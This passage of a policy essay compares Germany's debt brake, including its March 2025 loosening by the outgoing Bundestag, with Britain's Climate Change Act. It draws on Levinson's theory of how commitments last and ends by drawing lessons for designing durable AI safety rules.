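The European Union postponed its main AI duties before they began, so nobody knows how well they will hold once companies have to comply. Two older commitments offer a longer record. In 2009 Germany put a limit on government borrowing into its constitution, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament to change. Britain had put a limit on greenhouse gas emissions into an ordinary statute in 2008, which a simple majority can repeal. Germany has since loosened its limit while Britain has tightened its own, although the Conservative Party, which helped pass the British act, now promises to repeal it.

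### Germany's limit on borrowing

Germany's debt brake limits the federal government's deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP a year, after adjusting for the business cycle. It originally allowed the 16 states no such deficit. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or another emergency beyond the government's control, but they must adopt a plan for repaying the extra debt.

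The debt brake serves the purpose that Amador and colleagues modeled. In *The economic consequences of fiscal rules*, Potrafke (2023) explains that politicians are tempted to spend before elections and put off repayment, and that governments often have a reason to run up debt to constrain their successors. The debt brake therefore has a defense that most entrenched policies lack, because it limits one way today's majority can bind tomorrow's. Hohnerlein would still leave such rules to ordinary politics.

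The Bundestag suspended the debt brake during the pandemic, but the rule still constrained the government. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government wanted to spend much more on the military than the limit allowed, so it set up a separate fund of €100 billion, which required a constitutional amendment. It also tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck that down in November 2023. A year later the governing coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) collapsed in a dispute over whether to suspend the limit again.

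### The vote before the new parliament met

Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) won the election of 23 February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Nine days later Merz and the SPD proposed to exempt most defense spending from the brake, let the states borrow a little, and create a €500 billion fund for infrastructure.

Amending the debt brake required a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, and the newly elected Bundestag was due to meet on 25 March. Eunews (2025) reported that two parties would together have enough seats in it to block any amendment. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) opposed loosening the debt brake, and the Left opposed more military spending. Merz therefore put the proposal to the outgoing parliament.

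| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 733 | 630 |
| Votes needed for an amendment | 489 | 420 |
| Seats of CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens | 520 | 413 |
| Margin | 31 to spare | 7 short |

According to DW, the Greens demanded that €100 billion of the new fund go to climate projects in return for their votes, and got it. On 18 March the old Bundestag approved the package by 513 votes to 207 in what Michigan Public's *German lawmakers approve huge defense and infrastructure spending* (2025) describes as its final meeting. The package also needed 46 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. IamExpat (2025) calculated that states governed only by the three parties had 41, so the package needed votes from states where other parties shared power. The Bundesrat approved it on 21 March.

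Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) recounts that members of the Left, the FDP, the AfD and a smaller party, the BSW, had asked the Constitutional Court to stop the special session. The court refused, because under the constitution an old Bundestag keeps its full powers until the new one meets. The session was legal, but a two-thirds rule is supposed to ensure broad agreement, and this agreement came from a chamber that voters had just replaced. Greece's procedure would have prevented this, since it requires a vote in the parliament that follows an election.

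### Who bound whom

The CDU/CSU and the SPD adopted the debt brake together in 2009, four months before an election. The federal limit applied in full only from 2016, and the states' limit from 2020. Angela Merkel was chancellor both when the rule passed and in 2016, so she had to govern under it, though low interest rates and steady growth made that fairly easy. Her case counts against Seip's remark that politicians only ever bind others, although the dates alone seem to support it.

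The rule constrained the coalition of 2021 to 2024 much more. That coalition had a majority in the Bundestag but far less than two thirds of the seats. The constraint was something like self-binding for one coalition party, the SPD, which had helped to write the rule. The Greens, who were also in the coalition, had voted against the rule and were bound by a restriction that their opponents had imposed.

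In 2025 the two parties that had adopted the debt brake loosened it with the Greens' help, so turnover explains little of the change. Part of it looks like learning, because in the weeks around the election many Europeans came to doubt that the United States would still defend them. The infrastructure fund is harder to explain as learning, because Germany's bridges and railways had been deteriorating for years, and Merz knew that when he was campaigning for the debt brake.

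The amendment also limited the new parliament, though less than it might seem, because an exemption from a borrowing limit permits borrowing without requiring it. A new majority that disliked the extra debt could leave it out of the budget. The voters who lost out were those who had just given the AfD and the Left enough seats for a veto, with slightly under 30 percent of the vote between them. The Left's Heidi Reichinnek called the package "a blank cheque for armament", according to DW (2025), while the FDP's Christian Lindner objected to the burden on future generations. The two-thirds requirement now protects the exemption too, so a majority that wanted to stop its successors from using it would need 420 votes.

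### The loosened rule in 2026

The new government's coalition agreement promised an expert commission and a further reform of the debt brake by the end of 2025, as quoted in Schuster-Johnson and Sigl-Glöckner's *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse* (2025). In April 2026 Reuters' *Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the commission's members had found no common ground. By July they were apparently going to give the finance minister three separate proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). Merz, now chancellor, said that month that the hurdles to another amendment were extremely high (dpa-AFX, *Merz*, 2026).

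The government has borrowed heavily under the amended rules. On 27 November the Bundestag approved a record budget for 2027, with €210 billion of borrowing (Euronews, *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn*, 2026). The economist Sebastian Dullien (2026), who calls the amended brake a debt rule that nobody can really want, estimates that it allows borrowing of about 4 percent of GDP a year. Defense accounts for 2.5 points of that and the infrastructure fund for 0.8, so the original type of limit now governs less than a fifth of the total.

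In its August report, *Public finances* (2026), Germany's Bundesbank accepts that some temporary borrowing for defense and infrastructure is reasonable. But it finds that the government interprets the exemptions very broadly and also uses the special loans to close ordinary budget gaps. It expects the deficit to reach about 5 percent of GDP by 2028, up from 2.8 percent in 2025. Using the loans to close ordinary gaps is better evidence of temptation than the March 2025 vote was, because a government that had only learned that it needed to spend more on defense would have no reason to use the loans for anything else.

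The Bundesbank proposes phasing out the defense exemption from 2030, which would require another two-thirds vote. FiscalFuture, a group that wants more public investment, warns in *Germany at a crossroads* that the mainstream parties may not hold two thirds of the seats after the next election. If so, neither those who want a tighter rule nor those who want a looser one will be able to change it.

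### Whether fiscal rules change behavior

Economists have compared many governments because one country's history cannot show what its government would have borrowed without the rule. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018), a meta-analysis, statistically combined the results of 30 studies published over about a decade. Taken at face value, the studies indicate that numerical limits restrain deficits and spending.

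Two problems weaken that result. The first is that governments that are already thrifty are more likely to adopt such rules. Suppose ten thrifty countries would run deficits of 1 percent of GDP with or without a rule, and ten others would run deficits of 4 percent. If only the thrifty countries adopt a rule, a simple comparison would suggest that it cut deficits by 3 points, although it changed nothing. Heinemann and colleagues found that studies that ignore this problem give biased results. They also found signs of the second problem, publication bias. In a 2016 version of the paper, they reported that journal articles were more likely than working papers to find a significant restraining effect. Once they allowed for both problems, the effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. Their estimate of its size comes from a small group of comparable studies, and they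 call it only suggestive.

Potrafke's later survey is more favorable. He concludes that rules reduce deficits and that strict rules work better than lax ones. Interest rate spreads over a safe benchmark are more than 1.5 percentage points higher in countries with lax rules than in countries with strict ones. His funding came from the Initiative New Social Market Economy, a lobby group that supports the debt brake and is financed by German employers. But he acknowledges the selection problem and says that few national studies deal with it properly.

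The strongest study in his survey avoids the problem. In 1999 Italy's central government imposed budget rules on the country's municipalities, and in 2001 it relaxed them for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Veronica Grembi and her coauthors compared towns just below that threshold with towns just above it, before and after the change. The towns had not chosen which rules applied to them and were otherwise much alike. In the towns with relaxed rules, deficits rose by about 30 percent over four years, and taxes fell.

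That is good evidence that a fiscal rule can change behavior, but Rome imposed this rule on the towns and could enforce it, and the towns could not repeal it. A national parliament that limits its own borrowing has no government above it. The most convincing evidence for fiscal rules is therefore about binding others, and is of little help in judging whether a country can bind itself.

Potrafke also describes a model by Alessandro Dovis and Rishabh Kirpalani in which a rule makes things worse. Local governments do not know whether the central government will punish those that overspend. If the central government has a poor reputation, a formal rule forces an early test of whether it will. The central government gives in, everyone learns that it will do so again, and local debt rises higher than it would have without a rule.

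### A British target for 2050

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 makes a government minister responsible for cutting the country's net emissions by 2050. The original target was 80 percent below the 1990 level. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to a 100 percent cut, usually called net zero.

A target for 2050 puts little pressure on anyone in office today, so the Act also requires carbon budgets, which cap total emissions over five-year periods. The government sets each budget about twelve years before it begins. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can set a different level, but they have to publish their reasons. They may lower the 2050 target by order only if climate science or international law or policy has changed significantly. This works like a release condition, although it limits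 ministers and not Parliament.

Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, the British Parliament can make or repeal any law, and courts apply the latest Act even if an earlier one tried to prevent it. The doctrine resembles the American rule against binding later legislatures, but the United States also has a constitution that stands above statutes, and Britain does not. British statutes are also easier to repeal than American ones, as Levinson notes, because repeal does not face the same obstacles of two chambers and a president's signature. The House of Lords can usually only delay a bill that the elected House of Commons wants.

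Parliament once tried a two-thirds rule. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, calling an early election required the votes of two thirds of all members of the Commons, or 434, unless the government had lost a vote of confidence. On 28 October 2019 the government asked for an election and got only 299 votes. The next day the Commons got around the rule by passing a short bill that needed only a simple majority and set an election date regardless of the 2011 Act.

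The Climate Change Act has no such lock and has still lasted for 18 years. The Commons gave it final approval by 463 votes to 3. The Conservatives, then in opposition, had pressed for a law of this kind, so they had already agreed to the restriction when they took power in 2010. Conservative prime ministers governed until 2024, and the country met its first three carbon budgets, though the recession after 2008 made the early ones easier.

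Courts could also enforce the Act while it remained in force. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. A government with a majority could have changed the Act in response, but it revised its plans instead. This shows that an ordinary statute can bind ministers quite firmly even though it cannot bind Parliament.

The parties no longer agree on the Act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if the party won the next election. Theresa May, whose government had adopted the net-zero target, called this a catastrophic mistake. The Conservatives have been out of office since July 2024, so the Act remains in force. The next election is due by August 2029, and a party that won a working majority in the Commons could then repeal it.

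In the worked model, a tempted legislature postpones a burdensome rule, while one with new aims abolishes it. Rishi Sunak, the last Conservative prime minister, chose postponement in 2023, when he kept the 2050 target but moved the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. Badenoch's pledge is closer to abolition. She thinks the targets make energy too expensive and is asking voters for permission to drop them, which Waldron would presumably not object to.

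The Act's long life is therefore weak evidence that it bound anyone. Until 2025 no large party wanted to repeal it, so it has not yet been tested against a majority that does. The selection problem with fiscal rules also applies here, since a parliament that votes 463 to 3 for climate targets would probably have cut emissions to some extent without them.

### What holds in place of ropes

Levinson argues that placing a rule in a constitution is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it last. A majority can ignore or reinterpret a constitutional rule, and many policies outside the constitution are very hard to undo. For a commitment to last, he argues, the people with power over the matter must have an interest in keeping it, and the arrangement that gives them that power must be stable. In his view, most accounts of political commitment simply assume that the arrangement is stable. For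 example, anyone who says that courts will enforce a promise must still explain why people obey the courts.

He finds several forces that can keep a commitment in place when nothing physically binds the parties. People who have invested time and money in an arrangement resist losing that investment. A policy can enrich its supporters or drive out its opponents. Rival parties may respect a restraint because each expects to need it when the other is in power. Sometimes almost any settled arrangement is better than continued conflict, and people get used to what they have.

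Some of these forces supported Britain's climate policy. Levinson's example is emissions trading, which creates businesses that profit from it and will defend it. Wind farm developers in Britain have a similar interest in emissions targets. The country's last coal-fired power station closed in 2024, which removed one group of likely opponents. But many people who pay for the policy, such as drivers and households with gas boilers, still vote.

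The debt brake had less support of this kind. Its main beneficiaries are future taxpayers, who are scattered and many of them not yet born. It constrained groups that could organize, including state governments and the armed forces. Since March 2025, arms manufacturers and builders have been expanding with money the government borrows, which gives them a reason to oppose tightening the brake. The Bundesbank's plan to end the defense exemption will therefore meet more resistance in 2030 than it would today.

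Levinson also explains why institutions tend to outlast single policies. He imagines a divided university faculty that could never agree on any one appointment but may still accept an appointments committee, because each faction expects to win some of the time and nobody wants to fight over every post. The committee lasts because it decides many questions whose outcomes nobody can predict.

This helps explain both cases. The German government obeyed the Constitutional Court in 2023 despite great political damage, perhaps partly because the court decides thousands of other matters and every party sometimes needs its rulings. The Climate Change Committee lacks this protection because it deals with one subject and nearly always advises deeper emissions cuts. A party that dislikes the advice can expect to go on losing, so it has little reason to keep the committee. By Levinson's reasoning, the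 Act was always likely to be fragile once the parties disagreed about its aim.

His account fits the German amendment less neatly. The formal barrier held in March 2025, in that nobody ignored it or got around it. Merz made concessions to the Greens to win their votes and rushed to hold the vote while parliament could still supply a two-thirds majority. Without the two-thirds requirement, the 2021 coalition could have loosened the debt brake by a simple majority if the FDP had agreed. The requirement affected when and on what terms Germany loosened the debt brake, but probably not whether it did.

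### From debt and carbon to AI

Neither Levinson nor Potrafke discusses AI, so the comparison with AI rules is an analogy. The British combination of a duty to plan, an independent committee and a duty to explain publicly any departure from its advice would be the easiest to adapt to AI. A legislature could require ministers to publish a plan for controlling dangerous models, have a technical committee assess it, and let courts reject a plan that did not meet the law's requirements. A later majority could still repeal all of this by an ordinary vote, but it would have to do so openly.

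Levinson's reasoning suggests giving that committee more than one task. If it only recommended tighter limits, developers and their allies would want to abolish it. If it also certified systems as safe to sell, or told regulators when a rule had become unnecessary, it would sometimes give each side what it wanted. But companies that need its approval might then put more effort into influencing it.

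Outgoing majorities are a problem for AI rules too. A supermajority requirement offers voters little protection if the old legislature can still amend the rule for a month after an election. Drafters who want the requirement to reflect broad and current agreement could bar changes between an election and the new legislature's first meeting, except in emergencies.

Fixed numerical limits like these would work poorly for AI. Apart from inflation, a euro of debt or a ton of carbon dioxide means much the same in 2050 as it did in 1990, so a limit on either can stay in place for decades and still restrict what legislators meant it to. But the amount of computing power it takes to train a dangerous model can change. Britain sets its carbon budgets about twelve years ahead. An AI budget written twelve years ago would have regulated the wrong things, because researchers had not yet published the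 transformer, the design on which today's chatbots are based.

Both older rules also rely on correction after the fact. Germany can repay debt it took on in an emergency, and Britain can make up for exceeding one carbon budget by cutting emissions more in the next, though the extra warming does not quickly go away. Annual reports are frequent enough for problems that build up slowly. If the danger is a single AI system that escapes human control, a report the following year comes too late, so a rule has to work before the company trains or releases the model.

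The politics may also be less favorable. Climate policy gradually shrinks the coal industry, whereas an AI safety rule leaves developers in business and probably growing, with more money each year to lobby against it. The firms that test and audit models would gain from the rule and defend it, much as emissions traders do. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as they do under the Illinois law, the auditors have a reason to defend the audit requirement without wanting the audits to be strict.
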